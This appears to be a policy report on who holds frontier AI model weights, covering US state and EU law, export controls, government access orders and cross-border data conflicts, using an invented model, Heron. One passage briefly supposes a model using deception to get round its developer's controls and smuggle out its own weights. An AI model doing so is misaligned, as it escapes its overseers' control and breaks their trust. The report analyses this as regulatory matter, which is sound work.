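*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs that appears to be the nearest working system. Software at the cloud provider hashes everything that enters and leaves a training job. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, and a key generated there signs a record of the files, the program and the state of the machine. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back through earlier jobs at other providers.

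The records go into a log modeled on public logs and arranged as a Merkle tree. The log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. An auditor needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries includes a particular one. The auditor doesn't have to read the other entries, which would suit a log shared by competitors.

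Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a small model that ranks search results. The prototype lengthened training by less than 8 per cent. The largest model they name has about two billion weights, one five-hundredth of Heron's size. The protection did not fully extend to graphics chips, and they left training across many machines for future work. The design assumes that the log's operator is honest, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

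*Atlas* joins a model's history to evidence about the machines that produced it, but it doesn't add up a customer's compute across providers or track idle copies of the weights. The Python prototype from Ojewale and colleagues is simpler, recording training, deployment and approvals in a single hash-chained file with no protection for confidential entries. No published test appears to cover both the custody of weights and the use of compute across several commercial clouds. A realistic test would have two cloud providers exchange a large model while an insider at one of them tried to hide a second copy.

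## What do current laws and orders require of those who hold the weights?

None of the main American and European laws on frontier AI would require Alder or Linden, the two invented cloud companies, to record Heron's move from Oregon to Frankfurt. These laws apply to the companies that train models, and mostly require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only a few clauses concern custody of the weights.

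California legislated first with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes one core template behind all three laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, finds that they all emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends this approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

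The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this category. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other means.

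| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 FLOP; many duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Duty to secure weights | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | Same | Same | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure; the code adds specific controls |
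| Report of theft or unauthorised access | Within 15 days, but only if it results in death or injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Records and retention | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, for 5 years | Same | Same; also audit reports, for as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years | Under the code, a registry of where unreleased weights are stored |
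| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every 2 years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | Notice to the Commission; under the code, a report on each model before it goes on the market |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | No yearly audit in the Act; the Commission can demand information and access to a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
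| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### Security on the developer's own terms

California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The same wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

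The developer chooses its own practices and must then follow them. Heron's developer could promise to scan all its storage every night and hash every large file, or only to restrict access to authorised staff. Either promise might satisfy the clause if the company kept it. None of the states sets a minimum level of security like those RAND proposes. New York has the most demanding wording, because its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, whereas those in California and Illinois must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

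None of the three laws defines "unreleased". On a narrow reading, the clause would stop protecting Heron once it went on sale through a chat page, although its weights would still be secret and worth stealing. On a broader reading, the weights would remain unreleased until somebody published them. Neither reading would require an inventory of copies or a log of transfers.

The Illinois Act's framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, and the developer decides which safeguards go into the framework. Commentary sometimes makes the duty sound stricter. For example, Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, reads the Act as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027.

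The revenue test also leaves a gap for well-funded start-ups, which could train a model as large as Heron before reaching $500 million in yearly sales. Such a start-up would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not have to produce a framework, so it would not have to explain how it protects the weights. The civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, so the start-up could not be fined under these laws for failing to report.

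### When a theft must be reported

The states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a thief copies Heron on 1 March 2027 and the developer discovers the theft on 3 March. On 1 June, somebody uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies.

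The European code would require the developer to report the theft by 8 March. BCLP, a law firm, gives the limit as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and the theft of a frontier model would surely count as one. In the three states, the theft itself would trigger no report for three months. After the death, New York and Illinois would give the developer 72 hours to report from when it had reason to believe the theft had led to the death. California would give it 15 days from discovering the incident. The developer might never connect the theft to the death, because it would have no logs from a thief running Heron on rented chips.

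The laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't count as one until somebody has been hurt.

Two other kinds of reportable incident could include some thefts that injure nobody. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. The other is a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt, the developer might have to report Heron for smuggling out its own weights by such means, but not an employee who smuggled out the same file.

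New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader list of reportable incidents, which included theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape of weights, according to the National Law Review. The 2026 amendment replaced that list with California's definition, which weakened the duty to report incidents involving weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the amendment as a move towards California's law. California's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition that also counts a theft that damages property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the provisions protect.

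Investigators looking for stolen weights need to know about a theft within days, while the copy may still be on a server that somebody can seize. Requiring reports only for incidents that cause injury spares developers from reporting every suspicious log-in. Exempting only failed or trivial intrusions would do the same, but developers would still have to report the theft of an entire model.

### Europe's list of locations

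The European code comes closest to requiring a custody record. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers who follow it keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models. They must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage, and protect the weights in transit, in storage and in temporary memory. They must limit data centre access to staff who need it, and inspect these sites for unauthorised people and equipment.

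For Heron, the registry would be much like the developer's own inventory, listing the dozens of checkpoints saved during training and the disks and buildings that hold them. But it would not record how each copy got there, who moved it or who received it. If an engineer copied a checkpoint from one listed cluster to another and back, the registry could look the same before and after.

The registry is also internal, and a developer can avoid the code by not signing it, as Meta did in July 2025. Article 55 of the Act, which is binding, requires only an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. However, since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, so it could presumably ask a signatory for its registry after a theft.

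### Copies, transfers and the companies that host them

The Illinois audit could make a developer's promises about custody more reliable. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with whom it has no financial ties. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The audit covers the law's section on frameworks, so the auditor could check whether Heron's developer kept an inventory of the weights only if its framework had promised one.

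New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which large developers must renew whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. The statement gives the developer's names, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. No other clause in the three state laws is triggered when a model changes hands. If Heron's developer sold the model outright, the sale would require a new statement. Delivering a licensed copy to the bank would not change the model's ownership, so the bank would not be named in the statement.

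Giving the bank a copy would count as a deployment because it would make the model available to another party for use or copying. The developer would therefore have to publish a transparency report if the model was new or substantially changed. The report covers items such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but not the recipients. Giving the weights to an outside evaluator isn't a deployment, so it wouldn't require a report.

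None of the three states requires a record of every copy and transfer, and neither do the AI Act and its code. The RAISE Act lets New York's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to require lists of custodians, but a developer might challenge this as going beyond the Act.

These laws also place no duty on the cloud provider that hosts the weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or uses other companies' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act. California and Illinois also define a frontier developer by whether it trains models, so hosting alone shouldn't make a company one there either. In Europe, a separate law, NIS2, gives cloud companies general cybersecurity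 duties but none specific to weights. If Heron's developer wants Linden to keep logs or report a missing disk, it has to put that in the contract.

This is a serious omission because, after release, most copies of Heron are on other companies' machines. A developer's framework may describe how it chooses and supervises those companies, but these laws don't require Linden to keep logs, so a regulator may have none to inspect.

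### The first year of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reviewed California's law in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026). The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to verify their claims. The review finds that risks once thought hypothetical have been documented since the law passed, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and accessing outside databases without permission.

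The verification half is less developed. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider some basic choices still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of them has since joined the state office that receives those reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the group knows the system well but is not entirely detached from it.

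As of early December 2026, no official figures showed how often developers reported incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised totals in January 2027. Those totals will be a poor measure of weight theft, because they need not include thefts that hurt nobody. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Cloud providers' records of computing use would be one way to verify this.

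### Access before release under Executive Order 14409

A developer may also face pressure to show the federal government an unreleased model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, security agencies design a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. Participating developers then make those models available to the government for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

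In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that an executive order alone cannot compel companies to hand over models. She suspects they comply because resisting would hurt them more than complying. In the weeks after the executive order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

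The White House decided to keep the framework for these reviews secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "access" gives the NSA an account on the developer's servers, a sealed environment in which it can inspect the weights, or a copy of the file, which is the only one of the three that would give it custody.

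### A bill to make developers hand over the weights

Senator Mark Warner unveiled the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, on 21 July 2026. The bill would require developers to hand over a copy of each covered model. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would give the NSA access at least 21 days before the model enters commerce. The developer would have to provide the weights, configuration files, software libraries and runtimes (the programs that run the model).

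The NSA could not block a release or order changes. It would share guidance that the developer could ignore. A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without that guidance. The bill would also create a public registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listing each frontier model but, judging by King & Spalding's description, not each copy.

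The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by training compute. It covers models that show high performance on tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety, or that "could be modified" to do so. A board based at NIST would write and revise the tests. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that falls below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a developer might not know until late in training whether its model was covered.

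King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, Warner would have to reintroduce it.

### A copy in government hands

There is a good case for government testing before release. De Mooy, who criticises the present scheme, accepts the principle because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. With the weights, the NSA could also run tests that an ordinary account does not allow. It could remove Heron's safeguards or fine-tune it for cyberattacks, as a thief might, and measure the result. The bill's words "could be modified" practically require this kind of test. If Heron's weights were later found on a foreign server, the NSA could compare them with its own copy.

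Secrecy is probably the main practical reason for handing over the weights. If the NSA tested Heron on the developer's machines, the developer's logs could reveal which classified targets or techniques the testers used. A copy on the NSA's systems would avoid this, but the developer could not monitor it, as with the bank's copy.

The transfer would need an exception to the developer's defences. Sending Heron's two terabytes at the limit of ten megabits per second that protects it against theft would take 18.5 of the bill's 21 days. The developer would have to open a faster connection or deliver an encrypted drive by hand, and both sides would need to sign for it.

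After delivery, the NSA would need a rule on who may copy the weights, including any contractors, and a date for destroying every copy, though deletion would be hard to verify. It would also need to decide whether its staff could use Heron for purposes other than testing, such as intelligence work. King & Spalding's account of the bill mentions no such rules, though it notes that the bill leaves other matters open, such as what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days.

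If every developer delivered its weights to the same agency, a single break-in there could expose all of them, even though a classified facility may well resist spies better than a developer's own data centre. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If something similar happened to Heron, the developer might not learn of it in time to warn anyone or file the reports that state and European rules require.

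Critics of the present scheme object more to how officials make decisions than to the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' article criticises the NSA's director for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money and already have secure premises. Independent assessors would make errors easier to catch, but giving each one its own copy of the weights would increase the number of organisations that hold them. Testing in one shared facility would avoid that.

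De Mooy wants published criteria for covered models, a firm time limit after which release goes ahead by default, written reasons for any restriction, and a right of appeal. She also objects that about 100 organisations have early access to models under unpublished criteria. Her proposals would make the reviews fairer but would not by themselves protect the weights. To protect them, the safest default is probably to let the NSA test models in a sealed environment at the developer's site, and to hand over a copy only when a test can't be run there, with a signed log and a fixed deletion date.

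Conner also asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies will have to rely on American test results that they may not be allowed to see. If it doesn't, other governments could demand their own copies, and the developer would have no way to inspect those governments' records.

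## What happens when access to a model or to compute crosses a border?

The frontier AI laws would not require a record of Heron's move from Oregon to Frankfurt, but export law might restrict the move. US export restrictions depend on what crosses a border, who receives it and for what purpose. Shipping a chip or sending a weights file abroad gives a foreigner custody of it. Renting out chips or letting a foreign user query a model gives only access, and the chips and weights stay where they are.

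An export licence is a government permit for a transaction. The exporter tells the Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS can then approve the export, attach conditions or refuse. The same rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country.

An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law generally treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. US permanent residents are exempt. If Heron's weights were controlled, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa open the file could need the same licence as sending it to India.

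| What crosses the border | Traditional view in US law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chip, shipped to a foreign buyer | An export | Advanced chips need a licence for China and many other countries, and for companies with a Chinese parent anywhere |
| A weights file, sent to a foreign server | An export | No control specific to weights; general limits on embargoed countries, listed companies and military uses |
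| Computing power, rented by a foreign customer | Not an export | The chips need a licence if a foreign data centre uses them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Answers from a model, sent to a foreign user | Not an export | No general rule; for 18 days in June 2026, the government required a licence for two models |

The traditional view closely matches the distinction between holding software and being able to use it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS long held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

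### The control on weights that came and went

The first American control on model weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered certain advanced closed models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, so Heron would have narrowly qualified. According to the National Law Review, the rule required a licence worldwide, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. It also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad in facilities built around American chips.

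In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations, so for 18 months the government could in principle have started enforcing it again without notice. BIS deleted the control on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

As the rules are usually read, a developer can now send closed weights to most countries without a licence. A narrower control remains in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China. According to the National Law Review, one of the nine certifications the rule requires is a commitment by cloud companies that receive the chips not to transfer model weights trained on them. To check this, BIS would need records of the weights as well as the chips.

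### Renting chips from abroad

Under the traditional view of export controls, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in Malaysia. BIS closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

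TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. But a single rented server with eight H100s can run a stolen copy of Heron, and its TPP is about 1 per cent of the threshold.

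The rule regulates the chips and does not declare renting them an export. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips legally and later took on a large Chinese tenant, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a middleman who rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

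These requirements will produce new records. Chip suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether their customers come from the restricted countries. BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. For these exempt shipments, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report with detailed product information.

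But the threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share work "as a unified whole". A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching it. The rule also doesn't appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, so the company could still rent them in Virginia. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, had recommended blocking only listed companies from renting large amounts of compute, and watching smaller customers for signs that they were splitting up their work.

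BIS may also lack the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate and license remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and had not become law by mid-November. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

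The law is more settled on chip purchases by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which the Commerce Department addressed in guidance in May 2026. According to WilmerHale, sales to companies with an ultimate parent in China were already restricted before the November rule, while access through a third country's data centre is the open question. A chip register therefore has to record both the buyer's address and its ultimate parent.

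### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 itself. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

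The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check the company's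 account.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS had often used such letters for chip exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one:

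- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order easily. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown also considers it new for BIS to treat a model as controlled technology and access to it as an export, since BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of remote access. According to Tech Policy Press, the law was built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a model on an API is continuously available. The government did have a factual reason for concern, because Mythos-class models could reportedly find unknown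 software flaws and write code to exploit them.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. It released Mythos 5 only to American organisations at first and said it would coordinate wider access with the government, which therefore still influenced who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

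One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued because the shutdown cut off its employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order within days, so the episode set a practical precedent but did not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

### Knowing who the user is

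To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality or residence status of hundreds of millions of users. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, but does not show citizenship. The order treated a French student in Boston as a foreign person, but not an American tourist in Paris. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI companies and their customers needed to consider controls on users' nationality.

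Business accounts are harder still. If a law firm in Chicago builds Heron into its document system, Heron's developer sees requests from the firm's server but not the employee in Toronto who typed them. The firm would have to check its staff and pass on the result, and a reseller would have to do the same for every customer. None of the usual identity checks on cloud customers extends to these individual users.

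The trusted-partner exemption avoided most of this difficulty by using a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, instead of asking about each user's nationality. That is workable for a few powerful models with a few hundred customers, but it gives the government a say in who those customers are. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. If it does so widely, it will be better prepared for another order, but a leak of its user records would do more harm.

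### How other governments reacted

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that everyone would suffer if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, the National Law Review reports. The summit produced no agreement on foreign access.

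RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that the order will strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own models and computing power. The European Commission had just proposed a law to expand European cloud and AI infrastructure, and British companies including BAE Systems had announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. Such plans take months to prepare, so the order is unlikely to have caused them, but it gave their supporters a concrete example of the risk of relying on another country's AI.

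RUSI also contrasts the White House's scheme for examining models before release with the powers of the EU's AI Office. The White House scheme is voluntary and has a classified threshold. The AI Office can demand access to a model for evaluation under a published law, so companies can read the rules beforehand.

### Published weights

A country that fears losing access can also turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Export controls barely apply to them, because US regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain without restriction. If Heron's developer put the weights on a public website, someone in Tehran could normally download them without a licence. The January 2025 rule also did not restrict published weights.

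The US government could try to control the publication of model weights, but only by developers under its jurisdiction. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American licence requirement would not have kept their weights offline. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models.

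Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints" after developers have lost control of a model. The most obvious chokepoint is chips. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but serving it to millions of people takes thousands of chips, which officials can license and count. Cloud companies can also close the accounts of customers who misuse a model, if they detect the misuse. These controls can limit large-scale use, but they would do little to stop a criminal group running a model on one server.

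### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. Opponents of licensing can point to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court also held that source code was protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

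The reply is that nobody writes or reads a trillion weights the way people write and read source code. Weights are closer to a machine part, and a government that restricts them because they can help with cyberattacks is regulating what they do. A third appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at the program's function. But researchers do study weights and learn from them, so the comparison with a machine part isn't perfect.

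Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they want to stop a film, and to prove their case there. A licensing office for weights could work under similar rules. The June letter had none of these protections and applied "until further notice", although it restricted a commercial service and not the publication of a file. Deadlines and court review would slow the government somewhat, but they would also make a licensing system more likely to survive a legal challenge.

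### When one state demands what another forbids

The November rule and the June order both give the government reasons to ask for records about foreign users, and many of those records are abroad. Suppose Banyan, an invented company in Singapore, rents 2,000 H100s at a Dublin data centre run by Alder, the invented American cloud. The chips have a combined TPP of 32 million. US investigators suspect that Banyan is training a model for a Chinese parent, which would have required a licence. They ask Alder for the names and log-in records of Banyan's engineers, the chip-hours used, and the latest checkpoint.

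The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider that receives a valid subpoena, court order or warrant to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored in the US or abroad. A subpoena can be enough for a customer's name and payment details, but the contents of files generally require a warrant from a judge.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data that Alder's Irish subsidiary handles, even if the data is about people who live in Singapore. Under Article 48, a foreign order to hand over such data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The GDPR allows some other grounds for a transfer, but European regulators interpret them narrowly. If Alder obeys the American order without a valid ground, it risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover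 or €20 million, whichever is higher. If it refuses, an American judge can hold it in contempt.

The engineers' names and log-in addresses are personal data, but Banyan's total chip-hours and the hash of its checkpoint normally aren't. The checkpoint itself may contain trade secrets. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if disclosure would break EU or member-state law. Alder's lawyers therefore have to consider each record separately.

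Alder can ask the American court to cancel or narrow the order. The CLOUD Act includes a specific objection for orders that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has an agreement with the United States. In 2025 Britain and Australia had such agreements in force, and the EU was still negotiating. Without an agreement, Alder can ask the judge to weigh Ireland's interests against America's, but American judges often order disclosure anyway. The investigators could also send their request through the Irish authorities under a legal assistance treaty. This would remove most of the conflict, but it can take many months, and Banyan could finish training and download the weights in that time.

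Singapore's privacy law would add duties for Banyan, but its parent company in China would be a bigger obstacle for American investigators. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving locally stored data to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the only document linking Banyan to its parent were in Shanghai, the investigators would probably never see it.

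Custody records can reduce these conflicts by listing staff only by number and leaving the names with the employer. Investigators could start with the company and its use of chips, and request names through the treaty only if they needed them. This would not remove the legal problem entirely, because the staff numbers would still count as personal data for anyone able to look up the names.

### What sovereign clouds change

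A sovereign cloud is a cloud service meant to keep data and operations under the control of one country or region. Some American companies offer versions with European buildings, staff and subsidiaries. These make unauthorised access from abroad harder, but the American parent may still have legal control of the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud operations. Customers could still lose service while the case continued.

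A cloud provider with European owners and no American parent offers stronger protection from US investigators, who would usually have to request data through a treaty unless the company did enough business in the US for a court there to claim jurisdiction. Encryption also helps if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable files. The provider would still have readable records of who paid and how many chips they used.

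European ownership doesn't exempt a cloud from US export law, because the chips are usually American designs. Under the November rule, the supplier must ask about the cloud's customers before selling it more chips. According to WilmerHale, if the cloud can't provide enough information, even if the reason is that European law forbids sharing it, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. Linden, the invented European cloud, might therefore have to choose between keeping a customer's details private and buying its next shipment of Nvidia chips.

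A sovereign cloud that runs an American model may also be vulnerable to a shutdown ordered in the United States. If Linden's copy of Heron in Frankfurt must regularly renew its permission from a key service in the United States, an order like the one of 12 June could stop the copy at its next renewal. Linden could avoid this by running the key service itself, but the developer could then no longer withdraw permission from a stolen or misused copy.

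## Could governments that distrust each other check such records?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each would keep records of its chips and training runs, and each would suspect the other of cheating. To rely on the other's records, a government would have to check that the entries are true and that no chips or data centres have been left out. But neither would hand over its weights, its training methods or the details of its military sites to prove that it was complying.

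Disputes of this kind have blocked inspections before, as Belfield recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons to protect their trade secrets.

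### Methods of checking

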